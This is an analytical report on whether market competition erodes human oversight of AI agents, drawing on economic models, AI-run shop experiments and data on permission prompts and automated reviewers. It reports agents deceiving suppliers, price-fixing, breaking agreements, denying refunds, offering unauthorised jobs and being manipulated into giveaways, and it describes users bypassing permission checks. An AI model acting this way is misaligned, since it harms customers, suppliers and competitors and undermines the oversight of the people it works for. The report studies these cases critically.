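The model's result also depends on its assumptions about demand. If laid-off workers moved to better-paid jobs, the result would reverse and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, given how much displaced workers have lost in the past, but they say layoffs have not yet reached a large enough scale to test the theory. The idea that many firms can rationally do what harms them all is much older than this model and doesn't depend on it.

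Bastani and Cachon (2025), in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, find that as AI becomes more reliable, it becomes prohibitively expensive to give human overseers an incentive to do the job well. This is probably because a reviewer who almost never finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking. If so, review gets more expensive just as it becomes less valuable to the firm under the review-cost rule.

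### Why careless firms may lose

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They think AI will spread through the economy much as electricity and computers did, and that people will keep control of it mainly because doing so is profitable. They write, "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

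They concede that if a person has to approve every action, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and either the approver starts approving everything without checking or a less safe competitor wins. But they regard this as an extreme form of oversight and expect firms to replace it with others, such as monitoring, audits and limits on what an agent can access. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether firms will replace approval prompts with something adequate.

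Narayanan and Kapoor think firms will keep people in charge of AI agents, for several reasons. They argue that superhuman speed matters in few real tasks, and that where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole. They also argue that an agent has to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important decisions, and that a firm will shut down and redesign one that breaks rules to finish a task sooner. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control, much as factory work moved from manual labour to running machines.

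Races to the bottom on safety do happen. Garment factories neglected fire safety, and similar races occurred among meatpackers, steamboat companies, mines and early airlines. The firms could push the costs of poor safety onto others, and customers could not judge how safe a product was. The races ended once regulation, such as inspections or liability, made firms bear those costs.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious and open about its safety record, leads in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes and lost its licence, which was a large part of why it fell behind. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla, which critics often accuse of using its customers as test drivers, faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety caused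 much of the difference in commercial success.

Four companies are a small sample, and a regulator, not the market, decided the licence. The example still counts against the claim that the less careful firm wins, but it doesn't show that markets keep a person in the loop. The winner, Waymo, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, though it was careful about how it removed the driver.

Social media turned out differently. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that TikTok pressured its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and that neither the market nor regulators did enough about the possible harms. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, but researchers still disagree about how recommendation algorithms affect users. Car makers have also had a century of safety standards, though in the early decades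 the public did not hold them responsible for safety at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument, and they accept that a very large company might do catastrophic damage before its carelessness put it out of business. They also accept that regulators might act too late if adoption were very fast, although they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks.

Their critics challenge this last point. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control will be enough if AI systems do not share our aims. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI comparable to earlier technologies. Evidence from software development partly supports the critics. At the company that He and colleagues studied,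 human review of code weakened noticeably in little more than two years.

### When would each side be right?

Much of the disagreement is about whether a firm's carelessness will hurt it, and how soon. That depends on whether anyone notices its agent's failures, who bears the harm, and how fast its rivals fall behind in the meantime.

Visible failures reduce the gain from stopping supervision while competitors continue, the 14 in the game. If customers can connect a late delivery or a fraudulent charge to the shop's agent, some will leave, provided that a supervised competitor still exists. Harm that the firm bears itself has the same effect as the liability cost. An order for 1,200 tyres is both visible and borne by the firm, since the owner finds the tyres in her stockroom and has to pay for them, so she will be careful about such orders even without a law. But if her agent passes customer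 details to a dishonest supplier, she may never hear about it, and the customers may never find out where the thieves got their names. The same shop could therefore be careful with large orders and careless with personal data, and each side of the debate would be right about part of its business.

How soon a careless firm fails matters because its careful rival has to survive until then. Suppose each shop in the game needs a profit of 7 a year to support its owner. A shop earns only 5 if it supervises its agents and its rival doesn't, so with savings of 4 it can last two years. If unsupervised agents cause a serious public failure about every six months, the careful shop will almost certainly still be open to take on the customers who leave its rival. If such failures come once in ten years, the careful shop will probably have closed or copied its rival first. Competition then favors carelessness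 for years, even though it is unprofitable in the long run.

Rare, large losses are therefore the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A firm also learns least about these losses from its own experience, because three years without an accident could mean either that its agent is safe or that it has been lucky.

### AI developers and the promise to slow down

Companies that develop AI provide an imperfect test of the argument, because they decide how carefully to build and release a model, not whether a person should approve an agent's purchases. But caution slows them down while their rivals move ahead, and their leaders have discussed the problem in public.

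In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. In terms of the game, Anthropic had promised to supervise regardless of what its rival did, and now promised to do so only when it was well ahead.

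This fits the fourth step of the argument, and it comes from a company that presents itself as unusually cautious. But it is only evidence of what Anthropic feared, not of what would have happened if it had paused. The pledge was also voluntary, and a company that merely found it inconvenient could have given the same reason for dropping it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises his plan. Outside evaluators would work inside every leading AI company. Companies in democratic countries would agree, under a waiver from competition law, to limit the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China.

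Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI was one of them, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to admit independent evaluators, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Firms in a prisoner's dilemma would probably make such statements, because each would rather have everyone slow down than have nobody do so. But making them requires little of the firms. Under Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's theory, such statements change nothing unless something also changes what each firm gains by going faster.

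Amodei prefers regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. OpenAI has asked for common standards so that companies that spend longer on testing do not lose out to faster ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that a private agreement between competitors to slow down could count as an illegal cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful.

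The possibility of a cartel also makes the endorsements less convincing. The American Conservative argues that the rules Amodei wants would burden new companies and protect established ones such as Anthropic. Slower progress would also spare the leading companies some of the rising cost of each new model. They might therefore favour a joint slowdown even if it did nothing for safety, so their agreement is weak evidence that everyone else would be better off. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with the call for a slowdown, but he too has a commercial interest, because developers would buy fewer of his company's chips. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is under way but objects to letting the company currently winning it set the pace.

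Governments have not imposed the binding rule so far. President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, a belief like Trump's does more than any other factor to rule out an agreement. Depending on the stakes, both players may pause, both may race, or the leader may pause while the other catches up. In another case, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other won't, as with the two shops that had already stopped supervising.

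An agreement would also need a way to check that companies keep it. The New Indian Express draws a comparison with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not cover underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions.

Competition can also spread good practice, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This reverses the second step of the competition argument, in which buyers reward speed, because here employees reward caution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He likes the mechanism but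 objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to use it, which encourages others to race as well.

Both companies have since delayed training of their most advanced models without waiting for a law. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both acknowledge that delaying hurts them competitively. So the claim that no firm can hold back alone is too strong, at least for a delay of weeks or months by companies at the front of the field. Alberto expects other companies to struggle to catch up with these two, so a short delay would harm them less than it would harm most of their rivals.

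## Can an AI agent run a business at a profit?

The competition argument assumes that unsupervised agents let a firm sell more cheaply or deliver faster. If the agents lose more money than they save, the firm's rivals have no reason to copy it. Since 2025, several experiments have put an agent in charge of a small business to test whether it can make a profit. Most of them involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that studies how AI agents behave when they have money and tools.

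A report that an agent made a profit can mean different things. The agent may have made money in a simulation, with simulated customers and suppliers. It may have made money in a real shop where people fetched the stock and corrected its mistakes, but their time was not charged to the shop. Or the revenue may have covered all costs, including rent, wages and computing. A firm that wants to replace a manager with an agent needs to know whether revenue would cover all costs, and none of these experiments has shown that it would.

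### A fridge in Anthropic's office

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web for products, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking for physical help.

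Claudius chose the products and prices. Its emails to the wholesaler went to Andon Labs' staff, who played that role without the agent's knowledge. They also supplied the goods and came to the office to restock the shop.

The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came from metal cubes, which became popular after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten one. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that stocked it for free. For a while, it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

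Employees also talked Claudius into giving them discounts and free items. One of them questioned the point of a 25% discount for Anthropic employees when almost all the customers worked there. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. It suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, and thought that better tools and instructions would fix many of the failures. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly intervened.

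### An AI chief executive

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and orders, collect payment before ordering, and compare suppliers' prices in a web browser. It still could not pay suppliers, because Anthropic wanted a human involved in every purchase.

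Claudius also got a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, rather than part of it as a discount does. Its arithmetic was also unreliable. In one message, it set a revenue target of $15,000, reported $2,649.20 so far, and gave the gap as $12,287.25, which was about $64 too little.

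Cash was in effect an automated reviewer, and its record supports Catalini and colleagues' concern about using AI to check AI. Anthropic found that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as one might expect since both ran on the same model. The business may have improved in spite of Cash. Anthropic got better results from a simple procedure that made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. This led to higher prices and longer but more realistic wait times.

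Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the newer models, because the tools and instructions also changed and employees were growing tired of haggling.

People still did much of the work, approving purchases, delivering goods and stocking the shelves in all three cities. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it much easier to sell some of the tungsten cubes at a profit. Anthropic gives no figure for the cost of this help or of the computing, so the improved margins are not evidence that the business covered all its costs.

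Employees also had to stop some of the agents' plans:

- Claudius and Cash were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts.
- After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour. This was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.
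- During a vote on the CEO's name, an employee convinced Claudius that a man called Mihir had been elected CEO, and the project's staff had to put Cash back in charge.

Wall Street Journal reporters testing a vending machine in their newsroom got it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Most vending machines don't have customers who try this hard to cheat them, but one that gives away products to anyone with a convincing story would probably attract such customers.

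By June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson was much more positive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes him as doubting that humans could do much better than the office vending agent. Petersson may be right about the agent's decisions, but he gave no financial accounts to support the claim.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs uses a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, to test many models under the same conditions. An agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It goes bankrupt after missing ten days of fees. The agent finds suppliers on a simulated internet, negotiates by email, and decides what to stock and what to charge. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers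 demand refunds.

The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, far more than the agent can hold in context. The agent therefore has to rely on notes and reminders, and if it forgets an order, it may place it again.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged a final balance of just over $8,000, according to Futurism. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500. Both made money, but Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, nearly eight times the score of Opus 4.6. That estimate is a calculation, not the result of a person running the machine for a year. Newer models have not always done better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls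 Opus 4.8, released in May, a step back in performance.

A simulated profit also depends on which costs the simulation includes. The daily fee comes to $730 a year, about three days' rent on Andon Labs' real shop in San Francisco. Computing is a larger cost. The agent's instructions list a price of $100 per million tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). A run uses 60 to 100 million tokens, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000 at that price. Opus 4.6 had about that much left at the end of the year, so if its reported balance doesn't already include the charge, subtracting it could leave little or nothing.

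### Price-fixing and broken promises

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. In July 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, compete for a simulated year. Opus 5 won with an average of $11,182, a record according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. This isn't comparable with the $8,000 Opus 4.6 earned without competitors.

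The agents soon began to coordinate their prices. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when each bottle cost all three agents $1.50. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. TechFeed reports that Andon Labs counted 11 violations of these agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while Kimi K3 lost business to cheaper rivals.

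Opus 5 also started a wholesale business that nobody had asked for, and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It falsely told suppliers it had better offers elsewhere, and ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds.

Earlier models had done similar things. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, while also buying from others. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations.

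Some of the profit in these runs therefore came at the expense of suppliers, customers and competitors. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would miss this harm and see a successful agent. In a real market, she might also face prosecution for price-fixing, and the balance does not include that cost.

It is less clear that dishonesty is necessary to win. Andon Labs found no deception and fewer cartels in Opus 4.8's runs, but also lower scores, which seems to support the idea. But GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with "clean tactics" while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The article's source is a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, though he was citing Andon Labs' results.

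People also disagree about how much a simulation reveals about real behaviour. Five days before Andon Labs published the Arena results, Anthropic reported that, in its own tests, Opus 5 was the least deceptive of its recent models. A model that recognises a simulation might treat a lie to a supplier like a bluff in poker. Petersson answers that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models reliably can.

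### A gift shop in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real shop run by an agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and told Luna to turn a profit. Luna, which at first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found painters, interviewed job applicants and chose the stock. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times reprint, describes a shop with too many candles and no price tags. Luna had ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It had also mismanaged the staff schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days.

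By September, a little over $60,000 of the budget remained. *KI-Agentin Luna* (etailment, 2026) puts revenue and the bill for the AI model at about $20,000 each. The table adds the rent and assumed wages for one clerk.

| First five months | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20,000 | Reported |
| Rent | −$37,500 | Five months at $7,500 |
| AI model | −$20,000 | Reported |
| One clerk | −$19,400 | Assumes 40 hours a week for 22 weeks at $22 an hour |
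| **Result before stock and fittings** | **−$56,900** | |

On this estimate, the shop lost about $57,000 before paying for stock. The budget fell by only about $40,000, so Andon Labs probably paid some of the bills from other funds. Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. Actual revenue was about $130 a day. The $500 estimate itself looks too low, because that amount would roughly cover the rent, the AI model and one clerk, with nothing left for stock.

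The AI bill alone came to about $4,000 a month. The shop's best-paid clerk, at $24 an hour, would earn about $4,200 a month working full time. Luna is available at all hours, but the shop saves little or nothing by using it as manager instead of a clerk.

The losses don't prove that an agent can't run a shop. The rent is high, and many new shops lose money in their first months even under an experienced manager. The founders made some of the unhelpful choices themselves, such as leaving off the price tags so that customers had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that they aim to find out what the agent can handle, not to profit from retail. Without a similar shop under a human manager, nobody can say how much of the loss Luna caused.

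### How much of the managing do people do?

The first dismissal at Andon Market suggests that people still take part in decisions at Andon Labs' businesses, although Petersson told Lichtenberg that the company's agents run real businesses without a single human decision-maker. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna, the store's AI manager, had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. Luna acted only after the company's staff prompted it to search its memory for policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. It then recommended dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

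Andon Labs legally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. Its software compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule. Andon Labs staff can step in through Slack, and have done so several times because Luna overlooked labour law. One clerk said, "It's almost like I'm running the store", and compared Luna to an AI with a checklist.

Luna's faults as a manager are very different from those of the agents in the Arena. In July, when Luna was running on Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue". The same model formed cartels in nine of 12 simulated runs. A model that drives a hard bargain in a simulation may still be too soft on the people it works with, so a firm can't assume that an agent will show the same faults at work as in a test.

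Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona manages human baristas. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the café sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink in its first month. Less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000, though much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, had ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. It sometimes missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. According to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in Willison (2026), when the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

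The café was still unprofitable in November, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), even though Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model. Over the summer, Mona had noticed that unsold pastries were going to waste and stopped ordering fresh food. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball, and customers who came for lunch walked out. Unlike the napkins, this mistake would not stand out on an invoice, because it reduced both spending and waste.

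Petersson accepts that agents do better in simpler businesses. He thinks they could already replace people in running a vending machine company, and expects them to be able to do the same at a retailer like Walmart in about two years and in health care in about five. He has a commercial interest in such forecasts, because Andon Labs has begun to offer other businesses Pion, the platform behind its own agents. But if he is right about the order, vending companies would face competitive pressure to remove human managers long before a shop with staff, a lease and busy lunch hours would.

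## How much supervision have firms and users already given up?

Firms can stop checking an agent's smaller jobs before it is able to run a whole shop. Programmers have given up the most supervision. Many let coding agents work without personally approving each action, and since August 2026 one leading coding agent has had software approve its actions by default. Surveys suggest that in other kinds of work, most agents take only a few steps before a person intervenes.

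### Longer runs and fewer approvals

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It draws on records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, and on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, which other firms use to build their own agents on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as reading a file or sending an email. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the records rather than read them themselves.

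Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, meaning how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew much longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, which Anthropic suggests was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

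Claude Code's default at the time was to ask permission for each action, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did so in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

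It is plausible that experienced users watch their agents carefully, but their interruptions are weak evidence of it. Users who approve each action can correct the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that require more input. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds. A user who stops an agent for being slow is paying attention, but might still miss a command that leaks a password.

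On Anthropic's public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex work, at 67% of tool calls compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. The 73% figure is probably too high, because when Anthropic checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. However, the records don't show whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later.

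The 0.8% figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because it is a share of actions rather than jobs. If the bicycle shop's agent makes 124 searches and then emails a customer in each job, every job ends with an irreversible action even though only 0.8% of the agent's tool calls are irreversible. Software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times in a session, also accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

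### Could agents handle more autonomy than they get?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. One reason is that the longest turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model. If ability were the only limit, a better model should have produced a sudden rise. So something else must have mattered too, but it could have been changes to the product, the tasks or the mix of users. The longest turns also got shorter after mid-January, although the models had presumably not become less capable.

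Anthropic also found that, between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Stepping in less often evidently didn't ruin the results. But the models also improved during those months, so the staff may simply have given the agent more freedom as it became more capable, which would not be an overhang.

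The third comparison is with METR's time horizon, which was nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, since a time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent runs. Many turns are also probably short because the user asked for something small, such as a one-line fix, and not because the user was holding the agent back.

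Later evidence supports part of the claim. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, reports that with an automated reviewer in place of most approval prompts, Claude Code worked nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The prompts had therefore been stopping agents that could have kept working. But removing prompts would lengthen the time between interruptions even if the extra work were bad. To establish an overhang that matters to a firm, Anthropic would need to show that the longer runs produce good work without supervision.

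### An automated reviewer becomes the default

In Claude Code's "auto mode", Anthropic has a separate classifier check each action before it runs and block any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. Claude then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

Anthropic took about seven months to move auto mode from an optional preview to the default in most of its apps:

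| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Optional preview in Claude Code for Team plans |
| July 10 | Available to all Claude Code users |
| August 14 | Default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October | Default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans |

The first of these dates comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). At that time, a company's administrator had to approve the feature before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Five months later, auto mode had become the default on some plans, and users on those plans had to opt in if they wanted to approve each action.

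By then, many users had already got rid of the prompts themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for June:

- A quarter of interactive sessions started in "bypass permissions" mode, which skips the permission checks.
- 62% of users had either used that mode at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.
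- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program lets the agent do almost anything, because it can write a program to do things the rule doesn't mention. Users approved 97% of the prompts that did appear.

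The new default therefore removes a human check for programmers who read every prompt, unless they switch back, and adds an automated reviewer for those who had turned off all checks, if they adopt it. In Anthropic's own test, that reviewer caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did. But people who had already chosen a different default kept it, or at most were asked once whether to switch, so some of those who ran without any checks have probably continued to do so.

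None of this is clear evidence that competition between firms drove the change. Vorwerck describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who hated approving permission prompts, while the company considered it too dangerous to skip them altogether. Before Anthropic released an automated reviewer, one engineer had started building his own, which approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. The engineer put up with the tedium, but the company would have borne most of the loss from a serious mistake. An employee in that position has a reason to drop review even when it benefits the firm on balance.

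Anthropic says that among Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, users of the mode ship about 25% more pull requests, but it doesn't explain what it compared them with. If it compared them with colleagues who kept the prompts, the adopters may have been more productive to begin with. If it compared them with their own earlier work, a better model could account for some of the increase. The figure also measures the number of finished changes, not their value, and Demirer and colleagues found that much of the extra output from coding agents never reaches a release.

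Vorwerck's examples show where companies kept a person involved, though Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so they are hardly typical. The Nuro engineer runs three or four sessions at once and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., then had three pull requests to look at in the morning. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out. An engineer at the payroll software company Gusto checks every tool call when he works on live infrastructure. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three still require human approval for actions that could do expensive damage or that reach someone else, which is roughly consistent with the review-cost rule.

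Larger customers have moved more slowly, at least officially. In August, Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers and for those who reach Claude through cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock, so that administrators could review the change. It planned to make auto mode their default within about a month, but on October 22 it was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before doing so. Some customers had already switched, including Garner Health, which made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Classmethod's *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found in September that the mode was available on Bedrock with newer models but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

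OpenAI also offers an automated reviewer. By July 2026, its coding agent Codex had an "Auto-review" mode and a "Full Access" mode, both of which appear in a security test that Anthropic commissioned. The test doesn't cover how many Codex users choose either mode, so the figures for Claude Code can't be applied to the whole industry.

### What firms in other industries report

Programmers are unusual because they can test an agent's work and undo most of its mistakes. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) covers firms in general, using a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. In the survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

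In the survey, 37% of respondents attributed at least some operating profit to AI, about the same share as the year before, even though 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. The profit figure covers all uses of AI, and new agents may take time to pay off. Still, if agents were already giving the firms that use them a large cost advantage, it would probably show in their profits. The survey so far offers little support for the first step of the competition argument.

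The survey also doesn't measure supervision. A firm that is scaling agents might have people approve every action or none. The most relevant results are for "high performers", the 6% of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and say it has brought their organisation significant value. In most business functions, they were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents. They were also more likely to have worked out how and when a person needs to check a model's output. The survey had only 92 high performers and can't separate cause from effect, so these results don't show that human checks are profitable. But they also don't suggest that the firms that profit most from AI have done so by dropping human checks.

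*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is an independent study that examined how far agents go on their own. It drew on interviews with 20 teams that had built agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025, and concentrated on the 86 survey responses that described systems already in use or in a pilot. Sixty of those responses reported how many steps the agents ran before a person intervened. In 68% of them the agents ran for at most ten steps, including 47% in which they ran for fewer than five.

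Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had set the order of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely. One agent that prepares insurance approvals, for instance, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Another only writes bug reports and cannot change the system it examines. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it used a sealed-off environment with strict automated tests. The teams accepted less capable agents to make them more reliable.

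Speed mattered less to these firms than it does in the argument for removing reviewers. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and some teams ran them in hourly or overnight batches. Even at that pace, the agents were often about ten times faster than the people who had done the work before. A firm that can wait overnight for an answer often has time for someone to check it.

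The sample is small and far from random, because many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A step can be anything from a quick lookup to a long piece of work. More importantly, the data predate auto mode and the models of 2026, so the number of steps may have risen since.

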